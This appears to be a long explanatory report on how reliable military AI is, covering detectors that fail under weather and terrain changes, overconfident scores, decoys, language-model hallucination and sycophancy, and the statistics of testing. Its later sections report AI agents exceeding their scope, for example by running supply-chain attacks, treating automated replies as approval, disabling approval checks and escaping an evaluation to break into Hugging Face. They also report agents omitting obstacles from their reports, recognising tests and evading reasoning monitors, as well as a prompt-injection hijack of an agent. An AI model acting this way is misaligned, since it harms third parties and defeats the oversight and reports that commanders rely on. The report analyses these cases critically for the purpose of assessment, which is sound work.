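On set 2, the hardest, the five detectors trained in bad weather did better but still found only about a quarter of the objects. The images were simulated and the detectors were modest, so a fielded system may lose more or less performance. Bloomberg has reported a similar pattern for Maven itself, which correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time in general and 30 percent in snow. Soldiers correctly identified them 84 percent of the time.

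New terrain can also make a system less accurate. For *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues, including US Army researchers, trained four detectors on aerial images of Selwyn in New Zealand and tested them on images of Utah at the same resolution. The detectors' average precision, a score that rewards finding vehicles without raising false alarms, was between 53 and 63 percent. When the team trained the detectors with artificial images of Utah, the scores rose to between 69 and 75 percent. The gain of 6 to 16 points gives a rough idea of how much the unfamiliar landscape had lowered the scores.

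General-purpose detectors, which can search for objects outside a fixed list, scored only 9 to 18 percent in Utah. Adapting a detector can also make it worse. Three existing adaptation methods that used no Utah labels scored below an unadapted detector of the same type, and one of them scored 29 percent, compared with 53 percent for the unadapted detector. Crews should therefore not assume that an update for their region has improved a tool until someone has tested it there.

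The enemy can also change the conditions. Probasco and colleagues point to models of shopping and traffic that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An army can change its habits within days, for example by starting to park its launchers in barns.

### Wrong answers with high scores

A drop in accuracy is more dangerous when a system's confidence scores stay high. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson's description of a test where this happened. An experimental US Air Force program had learned from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, and then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 percent.

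Military Times later described this as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test. He gave no sample size, and because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, his account doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. The case still shows how far a score can be from the truth.

The arithmetic inside many classifiers helps to explain why. The classifier produces a raw number for each label on its list, then converts these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. If the raw numbers are 4 for launcher, 1 for truck and 1 for bus, the score for launcher is

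e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e¹) ≈ 0.91, or 91 percent.

The percentages depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. Raw numbers of −4, −7 and −7 also give launcher 91 percent, although all three are much lower than before. If the image shows a combine harvester, which isn't on the list, the classifier still has to divide 100 percent among launcher, truck and bus. Training can make this problem worse, because it usually keeps pushing the percentage for the correct label towards 100 even after the classifier gets every training image right.

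Setting a high minimum score does not reliably solve the problem. A display that hid everything below 80 percent could still have shown many of the errors in Simpson's test.

### Old and mislabelled data

The age of a system's data can mean the age of the training images, the image on the screen or the database entry that the software attaches to it. Fang and colleagues' New Zealand images, for example, date from December 2012. Their age matters little if cars still look much the same from above, but training data that old would include no vehicle that an army introduced later. Position reports go out of date much sooner. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres from its reported position after half an hour.

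An entry in a target database can stay wrong for years because a building's use can change while the building remains. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* contrasts the speed of AI-assisted targeting with the ageing US target databases it relies on, in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Some targeting experts want software to compare entries with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. This could catch a wrong entry if the public map labels the building correctly, but not if the map is also wrong or has no label for it.

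Wrong labels are harder to notice than old ones. If the same people label the training and test images, and they mistake a type of fuel tanker for a launcher, the detector will learn their mistake and the test will count it as correct. Operators should ask who labelled the data and whether anyone checked the labels against independent evidence.

### Deception of sensors

An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Camouflage removes the patterns a detector responds to, while decoys supply them. In the 1999 Kosovo war, Serbian forces put out dummy tanks, and NATO aircraft bombed some of them. An enemy can deceive other sensors too, for instance by putting a heater in a dummy launcher or transmitting a false position for a ship. A data-fusion tool is harder to fool if its sensors measure different things, but only slightly harder if the enemy has planned for all of them.

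Unlike bad weather, an enemy repeats whatever fools the system. If a detector mistook one dummy in 50 for a launcher during testing, almost all the dummies in use a month later may be of that kind. A convincing decoy also resembles the training images, so it may get a high score and trigger no warning of unfamiliar conditions. Crews therefore need a way to check important detections without relying on the same sensor.

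### Errors that spread between systems

A data-fusion tool may take a label from a detector, a location from another program and a description from a database, and pass the result to software that recommends a weapon. Suppose each of these four steps is right 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all four will be right only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴).

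Copying can also multiply errors. One false detection may appear on a map, in a written report and in another unit's database, and an analyst who finds all three may mistake them for separate confirmations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include shared databases and direct links to other software among the defining functions of AI decision support, partly because they save people from re-entering information. A clerk who retypes information is slower but might notice an obvious mistake, such as coordinates in the sea. Shared errors can also reach more people than before. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

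Having several checks offers little protection if they all depend on the same faulty information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the 1999 NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade among past targeting mistakes. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate the intended target, a Yugoslav supply agency. He also said that none of the databases for checking targets had the embassy's correct location.

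### Signs of trouble

The most dependable sign that a tool is beyond its limits is a known change in conditions, such as snow, a new camera or a different altitude, because a crew can notice it without relying on the tool. Other signs are labels that flicker between frames, a sudden change in the number of detections, and results that make no physical sense.

Software can look for some of these signs. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests whether, and how quickly, tools that monitor a deployed model detect a shift. Speed matters because a warning that arrives after ten minutes of video is too late for a crew that acted in the second minute.

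Ngu and colleagues tried rules that discard implausible detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps a vehicle. On the hardest images, these rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 16 to 54 percent and lowered its recall from 14 to 13 percent. For the five detectors trained in bad weather, the rules raised precision by three points at most. An operator using the clear-weather detector would see far fewer false detections and might trust it more as a result, even though it would still miss 87 of every 100 objects.

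### Understanding the model or knowing when it fails

Some people hold that operators must understand how a model works, since a list of known failures covers only tested conditions. Others reply that operators need only know when it fails. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), early decision-support systems in the 1970s relied on decision trees, whereas newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. An officer could follow a decision tree branch by branch, but nobody can read a large neural network that way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that benchmark testing can instead show operators a model's limits and biases, so that they can judge its suggestions critically.

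How much a system's track record can guide operators depends on whether people can check its output. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, says a record of reliability is an adequate standard for classifiers that identify enemy vehicles, because people can in principle verify the answers and retrain the model. Language models that help plan operations pose a different challenge, according to the article. A staff that follows one plan never finds out how the others would have gone, so a track record is much harder to build. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask whether a commander would risk thousands of lives on a strategy that seems wrong in light of all their training and experience. Past failure rates would give that commander little guidance if the strategy were new.

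Cropsey, a US Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, favours a practical compromise in which AI is put to narrow uses where operators still have a good intuition of what the results should look like and can check its work. Operators then need to understand their own job well, which is more realistic than expecting them to understand the network.

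Operators seem to need a fairly simple explanation of why a system behaves as it does. Knowing the angle of the training images would have helped someone foresee the failure that Simpson described, but knowing how a neural network multiplies its numbers would not. For a recommendation system, the explanation must also cover what the software maximises and what it leaves out, because a plan can look excellent on a screen even if it ignores the pilots' need for sleep.

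### A briefing for a vehicle-detection tool

Heron is an invented tool that marks possible launchers and tanks in drone video. A brigade has tested it, with these equally invented results:

| Conditions | Launchers found | Tanks found | False boxes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, farmland | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Rain or haze, farmland | 70 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 2 |
| Launchers under nets, clear weather | 9 of 20 | Not tested | 0.5 |
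| Snow, or camera pointing straight down | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

An officer could tell a drone crew the following before its first flight with Heron:

> Heron draws boxes around possible launchers and tanks in daytime colour video. It doesn't show whose vehicle it is, whether anyone is in it or whether civilians are nearby, so a box is a reason to look again but never enough for a strike. The developers trained it on video from 2022 and 2023, filmed at a slant over dry farmland from between 1,000 and 3,000 metres. The enemy started putting nets over launchers this spring. Heron wasn't trained on those, and it missed 11 of the 20 we tried, though the test was small and the real figure could be better or worse. On your route, expect to pass a launcher about once every ten hours and almost no tanks. Over 100 hours, expect about nine correct boxes and 50 false ones in clear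 weather, or about seven correct and 200 false in haze. Heron can miss vehicles, so keep searching by eye even when there are no boxes. Use the score next to a box only to decide which box to look at first. It is not the chance that the box is right, and in our haze test half the boxes with scores above 90 were wrong. Switch Heron off if it snows, if anyone changes the camera, if you leave farmland or the altitude range, if you have to look straight down, or if boxes flicker or appear where no vehicle could be. Expect decoys too, as Heron boxed four of the five dummy launchers we put out, with high scores. Check with the thermal camera and look for tracks and people, but remember that a dummy can have a heater in it. If the brigade map also shows a launcher there, find out who made the entry and when, because it may be an old Heron box. Tell the AI safety officer about every false box and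 every launcher you find that had no box. This briefing is valid until 1 December. If the software is updated before then, don't use Heron until we have tested it again.

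## Whether language models and AI agents can be relied on

The officer could brief a crew on Heron in a few minutes because Heron does one thing, and the crew can check each box against the video. A language model has no fixed list of outputs. It might summarise intercepted messages and then draft a resupply order, and doing the first job well is little evidence that it will do the second well. An AI agent's mistakes are also harder to undo. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but an agent may have deleted a file or sent a message before anyone reads its report.

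### Invented facts and unstable answers

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. True statements are often the most likely continuation, which is why these models get so much right. But when the training data contain little about a subject, such as the commander of an obscure brigade, the model can still produce a plausible but invented name, which engineers call a hallucination. The invented name reads as smoothly as a real one, so readers can't detect the error from the prose alone.

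How often a model invents facts depends partly on how often it declines to answer. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models in September 2025, using short, deliberately hard factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. A buyer who compared only the correct answers would choose o4-mini, which was wrong almost three times as often. Both models are now old, and neither error rate applies to a current model summarising documents that an analyst supplies. A headquarters would have to measure the error rate for that task on its own documents.

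Small error rates add up in long answers, as they do across linked systems. If a summary makes 12 claims, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, about one such summary in five will contain an error. An analyst can find the errors by checking every claim against the original reports, but that uses up much of the time the summary saved.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Many models choose their words partly at random, and small changes in the question can also affect the answer. In 2024, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five language models for free-form advice in a simulated military crisis. Each model's answers differed in substance, and some of the recommendations had almost nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the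 random choice of words did.

Newer models may be more consistent, but a staff can easily check by asking an important question in several ways. If the answers conflict, the staff should not rely on any one of them. Agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are right, because one model can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever view the user states. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. Fanous and colleagues tested this in 2025 by disputing the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58 percent of cases, moving to a right answer in 44 percent of all cases and to a wrong one in 15 percent (figures are rounded). A user who doesn't already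 know the answer can't tell whether the model has corrected a mistake or made one.

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in a post titled "Ask Don't Tell" that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic the answer is. An intelligence officer who writes "I think the brigade is withdrawing, so summarise the evidence" may get a more one-sided summary than one who asks what the brigade is doing. Rank could make this worse. If a staff officer pastes in a draft containing a general's opinion, the model may rephrase that opinion, and the general may mistake this for independent support.

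### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Someone who writes a document can therefore include a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to it because so much of what they read comes from adversaries. The attack may slant a summary if the model only writes, or let the attacker use the model's access to email and files if it is an agent.

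Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, demonstrated the second danger in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they combined this kind of hijacking with ordinary software flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The testers were helping OpenAI find and fix such flaws, so the figure does not describe current agents. Even a lower rate would be only partly reassuring, because an enemy can reuse a document that works, as with decoys.

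### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have used simulated crises to see what language models do when the stakes are high. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the two best-known studies of 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

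In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner but both do badly if both betray. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when their opponents were hostile, with disastrous results. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible.

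For the 2026 study, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and only that model was told. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

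| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games. They are consistent with 14 appearances per model, 12 against rivals and two from playing both sides of a game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14 percent represents two games. In both, the accident rule caused the final step to all-out war, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

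More surprisingly, no model ever made a concession, although the list of actions included eight, from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. Against rivals, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which ends at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. In one game, Claude was close to total victory one turn before the end and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Staff could make a similar mistake if they tested a model only in planning exercises without time pressure and then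 consulted it in a crisis with only hours left.

A simulation like this can show that a tendency exists and that it changes with the scenario, and it lets researchers compare models under the same rules. It can't show how often a model would give a real staff bad advice. Payne's models played leaders whose choices took effect, whereas officers can refuse an adviser's proposal. No people played his games, so the results don't show whether people would have conceded more. The games had winners, and a model might write something different if its instructions described real cities. Developers have since released newer models.

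The 86 percent therefore does not measure the chance that Claude would recommend a nuclear strike to a general. A better test of the model's advice would give comparable staffs the same exercise, let only some of them use the model, and compare their plans. One version of the exercise should have a deadline, and another should make backing down the sensible choice.

### Ability without integrity

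Integrity has more of its ordinary meaning when applied to an agent than to a classifier, because an agent can exceed its orders and write false reports on its own work.

AI agents are quickly becoming more capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a late-2026 test on a simulated company network with strong defences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no humans defended the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. A real organisation would probably be harder to break into, but the newer models still did much better than the older one.

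Another AISI test, published in September 2026, checked whether agents stayed within the limits of their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others depend on. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI ran the test in a simulation and had turned off the filters that should block such attacks. Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to say which parts of the environment were in scope.

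Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, so asking for permission did not ensure that a person had approved the action.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from a simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. Both sets of results could be right, because an agent may behave better than its predecessor across a broad mix of tasks and worse in the particular situations that AISI built. Similarly, the launcher detector's flags were reliable in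 the staging area and mostly false on the highway. In one of the 34 cases, Astra disabled the requirement for approval of each action and then scheduled an automated task, which is a concern for anyone who relies on having a human in the loop.

Agents have exceeded their authority outside simulations too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of agents were involved. In an AISI test, agents also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how they could use the open internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed.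 Staff officers leave a lot unsaid in orders because they share training with the people who receive them, but they can't assume that an agent will fill the gaps in the same way.

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. Armed forces face the same trade-off, because they want agents that keep working when communications fail, but an agent that persists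 through every obstacle may also try to get around limits on its authority.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how far a model acts as people intend), but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This may be the worse fault for a commander, because an agent's report is often the only account of what it did.

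### Agents that recognise a test

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed signs of recognising a test, in its behaviour or written reasoning, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Such evaluation awareness is a problem because test results are a guide to real use only if the agent behaves similarly in both.

Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1 percent of tasks that it takes for tests and 10 percent of tasks that it takes for real work. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the testers will measure

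0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If it mistakes only 5 percent of real tasks for tests, its users will experience

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%.

The figures are invented, but they show why more testing of the same kind doesn't help. A thousand more runs would measure the 2.8 percent more precisely but would not help the testers find the 9.6 percent.

The bias can also run the other way, since an agent may do things in a simulation because it recognises that nothing real is at stake. AISI named the agent's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results. The rate in real use could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2 percent, although AISI's review of the transcripts and earlier incidents suggested that similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

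An agent's awareness that it is being tested weakens evidence of its integrity more than evidence of its ability. An agent that breaks into a well-defended test network has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test, but one that stays within its limits throughout a test may do so only in tests. Evidence of ability can still mislead, because an agent could deliberately underperform. Some apparent successes may also not be real, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

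Testers can look for signs of awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. But OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of that reasoning, mostly when testers instructed them to try, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. A transcript that shows no signs of awareness is weaker evidence if the model can leave them out. OpenAI warns in the notes to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

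### How armed forces plan to use agents

The US armed forces already use language models widely for office work. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for these tools, has reached 1.5 million users. If each user ran one agent task per day, and serious flags occurred at the same rate as in OpenAI's 54,218 tasks, there would be about 940 flags a day. Nobody has shown that this rate would hold in military work, but the calculation shows how faults that are rare per task can occur daily with this many users.

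The services have mostly started with tasks that a person reviews. The US Air Force is automating the preparation for promotion boards but leaving the choice of officers to people, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). The US Army is using AI to update its doctrine, and a leader of that effort compared the software to a "resourceful and motivated young officer who might not know all the information".

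Review is harder when the software produces more than people can read. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* describes a 2025 experiment in which two AI systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battle-management problems in an hour. A planner who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours. In practice, planners would review only the few solutions the software ranked highest, so much of the decision would depend on that ranking.

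The Air Force also plans to buy more than 150 collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with piloted ones, by the end of the decade. Their flight software differs from a language model, so AISI's results don't directly apply to it, but their operators also have to supervise an agent. A test pilot describes this problem in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*. When one of these aircraft first flew live with the common autonomy software, the agent was supposed to hold an altitude and speed inside a set area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot sent the aircraft onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

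Pilots traditionally treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. The test pilot argues that doing the same with an AI agent would waste its main advantage, finding solutions that people don't anticipate. He says operators have no guidance on how to tell an unexpected but clever solution from a fault. He proposes an "agent manual" that would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

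His argument is persuasive for surprising methods, but it shouldn't extend to surprising uses of authority. An operator can wait to see whether an agent's odd patrol route works, but should intervene if the agent leaves its patrol area, however clever the reason. The manual would need to state the limits on the agent's authority exactly, and the aircraft should enforce them mechanically as far as possible.

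The Air Force's debate in September 2026 also covered permissions. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. The service had issued a doctrine note on AI in April 2025 (JBSA News, 2025, *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence*). Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises would be key to trust in the new aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). These would give operators practice, but how much they would reveal about the agent depends on how closely they resemble combat.

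### Limited delegation or waiting

The usual argument for delegating now is speed. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports on a September conference panel about defence against drones, where industry speakers warned of fast and reckless enemy agents that may operate with less oversight. One speaker, Michael Hiatt of the weapons company Epirus, wants people in the loop at first and eventually outside it. His company has a commercial interest in this, but crews facing a mass of drones can be as short of time as those in missile defence. This supports automating drone defence, but a narrow system can do that without a general-purpose agent that also has access to the headquarters network.

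A better argument for limited delegation is that armed forces need experience with agents and can get it on tasks where mistakes do little harm. An agent could sort maintenance records or draft a supply request that a clerk then checks. Its errors would show how it behaves on real work, which tests may not reveal. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes a cautious version of this approach at Air Force Materiel Command, which will log every use of AI in a registry and must meet the criteria for each phase of its plan before starting the next.

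The argument for waiting to approve agents is about integrity. A more capable agent is more useful, but it also does more harm if it exceeds its authority, and reassuring test results are harder to believe when an agent can recognize that it is being tested. The models also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved one successor and released another within about three months, so a unit that spends half a year building a record with one model may no longer be using that model by the end. Waiting has risks too, because staffs without an approved agent may turn to unapproved ones, and an enemy may learn faster.

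For now, the evidence seems to favour delegating only tasks whose results a person can check and undo. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face also suggest that agents should be limited more by what they can access than by what their instructions forbid. For example, an agent that drafts supply requests needs access to stock records but not a password that would let it place orders.

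## What testing can and cannot show

Even an agent that only drafts supply requests needs test, evaluation, verification and validation before a clerk relies on it. Testers run the system and record what it does, and evaluators judge whether the results are good enough for the intended use. Verification checks the system against its written specification, while validation checks whether it meets the users' actual need. A launcher detector that finds 95 percent of launchers in daylight, as its contract requires, would pass verification but fail validation for a unit whose enemy moves launchers at night.

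### From the laboratory to the field

Testing usually starts in a laboratory, with data that the developers kept out of training. Testers can run thousands of images cheaply and count the errors for each type of target and weather. The results will look too good if the test images are frames from the same flights as the training images.

Engineers then connect the software to the real camera, radio and display, or to a simulation of them. Compressed video or a two-second delay can make a detector fail even if it did well on clean files. Trials on a range come next, often with the developer's own staff, who know the system's quirks.

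In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system on a realistic mission while another unit plays the enemy. Ideally, a comparable unit does the same mission without the system so that testers can see whether it helps. Testing continues after fielding. The unit using the system logs its outputs, checks a random sample that includes cases where the system raised no alarm, and stops using it if errors exceed a limit that commanders set in advance.

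The Patriot air-defence missile shows what tests can miss. In 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 US soldiers. Congressional investigators traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the software ran, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army tested Patriot with a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, contrast this with the tens of thousands of friendly sorties in the war, many of which had features the tests had lacked. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The operators had time to stop both engagements, but according to Razin and Alexander their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning it,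 which a test of the software alone would not have revealed.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see a clean run can ask how high p could be before such a run became unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 5 percent chance, then

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

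If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 clean trials. The system may fail far less often than the bound, but a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing every trial without a failure.

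Any failure during the test raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A strict test also rejects some good systems. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

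Small tests easily miss rare faults. If 500 aircraft had flown past a Patriot battery in testing, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights would have had about a 5 percent chance of appearing.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends partly on how often people use the system. An opinion article in War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. At that pace, this rate would mean about one failure a day.

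### Why 3,000 trials may be worth far fewer

Trials are often not independent. Frames from one drone flight share the same light, camera and terrain, so a detector that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right too. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a sample is worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster, and r measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 3,000 frames come from 30 flights of 100 frames each and r is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 59 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 5 percent, instead of the 0.1 percent it would be if all 3,000 frames were independent. More frames from the same flights would never provide as much information as 61 independent trials, so the testers need more flights.

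The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials have the same mix of cases as real use, but an enemy can change that mix. Suppose a detector fails on one in 10,000 ordinary trucks but on half of all trucks under a certain net. If one truck in 1,000 has the net during testing, the detector fails on about 0.06 percent of trucks overall. If the enemy then puts the net on half its trucks, the failure rate rises to 25 percent. Armed forces therefore use red teams, people who search for ways to make a system fail. A red team can find weaknesses that random sampling would miss, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to its results, because the team chose the cases deliberately.

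An update creates a version of the system that nobody has tested. Engineers usually rerun the old tests and assume that little else has changed. That assumption is reasonable after a correction to a menu but much less so after a developer retrains a language model. If an agent can detect that it is being tested, even 3,000 trials without a failure may show only how it behaves during tests.

### Testing the system and its operators together

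Razin and Alexander conclude that testers cannot assess a system's trustworthiness separately from its users, and must assess it more than once. The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the Pentagon set up with Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, tries to put this into practice. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the US Army's part of the work, which covers armed drones and armed four-legged robots. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live fire. They also filmed soldiers planning and carrying out missions, and built a virtual environment that reproduced errors people and machines had made at earlier events.

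The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. Eighteen soldiers in three groups used drones that dropped training rounds, and each group's drone had a different level of success. If the soldiers' trust was calibrated, the group with the least successful drone should have trusted it least. The exercise ended when all three drones were broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues treat the broken drones as important evidence about trust, but groups this small provide little evidence of how closely trust follows performance.

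The team also wrote its own questionnaire, because existing ones rely mostly on civilians or on young troops with little experience. It asked soldiers to choose between AI and a human "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. The researchers then used statistical analysis to look for groups of questions that people answered in similar ways. Three groups made sense: how well the device follows the mission plan, how dangerous it is, and how it compares with a soldier. In a fourth, questions that expressed trust counted against trust. The researchers concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and they were still analysing their data when they published. So far, the project has done more to develop methods than to establish whether soldiers trust these weapons the right amount.

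### Assurance cases

Since no single test covers every aspect of a use, engineers combine the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. In an invented case for the agent that drafts supply requests, the main claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ammunition requests will reach the depot with a seriously wrong quantity.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
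|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom writes a wrong quantity | 10 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen past requests (upper bound 1.7%) | The past requests date from peacetime |
| Clerks catch most wrong quantities | Clerks missed 9 of 300 errors that testers planted (upper bound 5.2%) | Clerks may check less carefully when errors are rare |
| The agent can't send a request itself | Testers tried to place orders through its account and failed | Someone may later widen its access |
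| The agent stays as tested | The unit has locked the software version and checks 50 random requests a week | The supplier may withdraw that version |

Multiplying the two upper bounds gives 0.09 percent, just under 1 in 1,000. Because each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, confidence in the combined figure is closer to 90 percent than to 95. The calculation also assumes that clerks miss the agent's real errors no more often than planted ones. A reviewer who doubts this assumption can ask for a different trial, which is easier than arguing about whether the agent is trustworthy in general.

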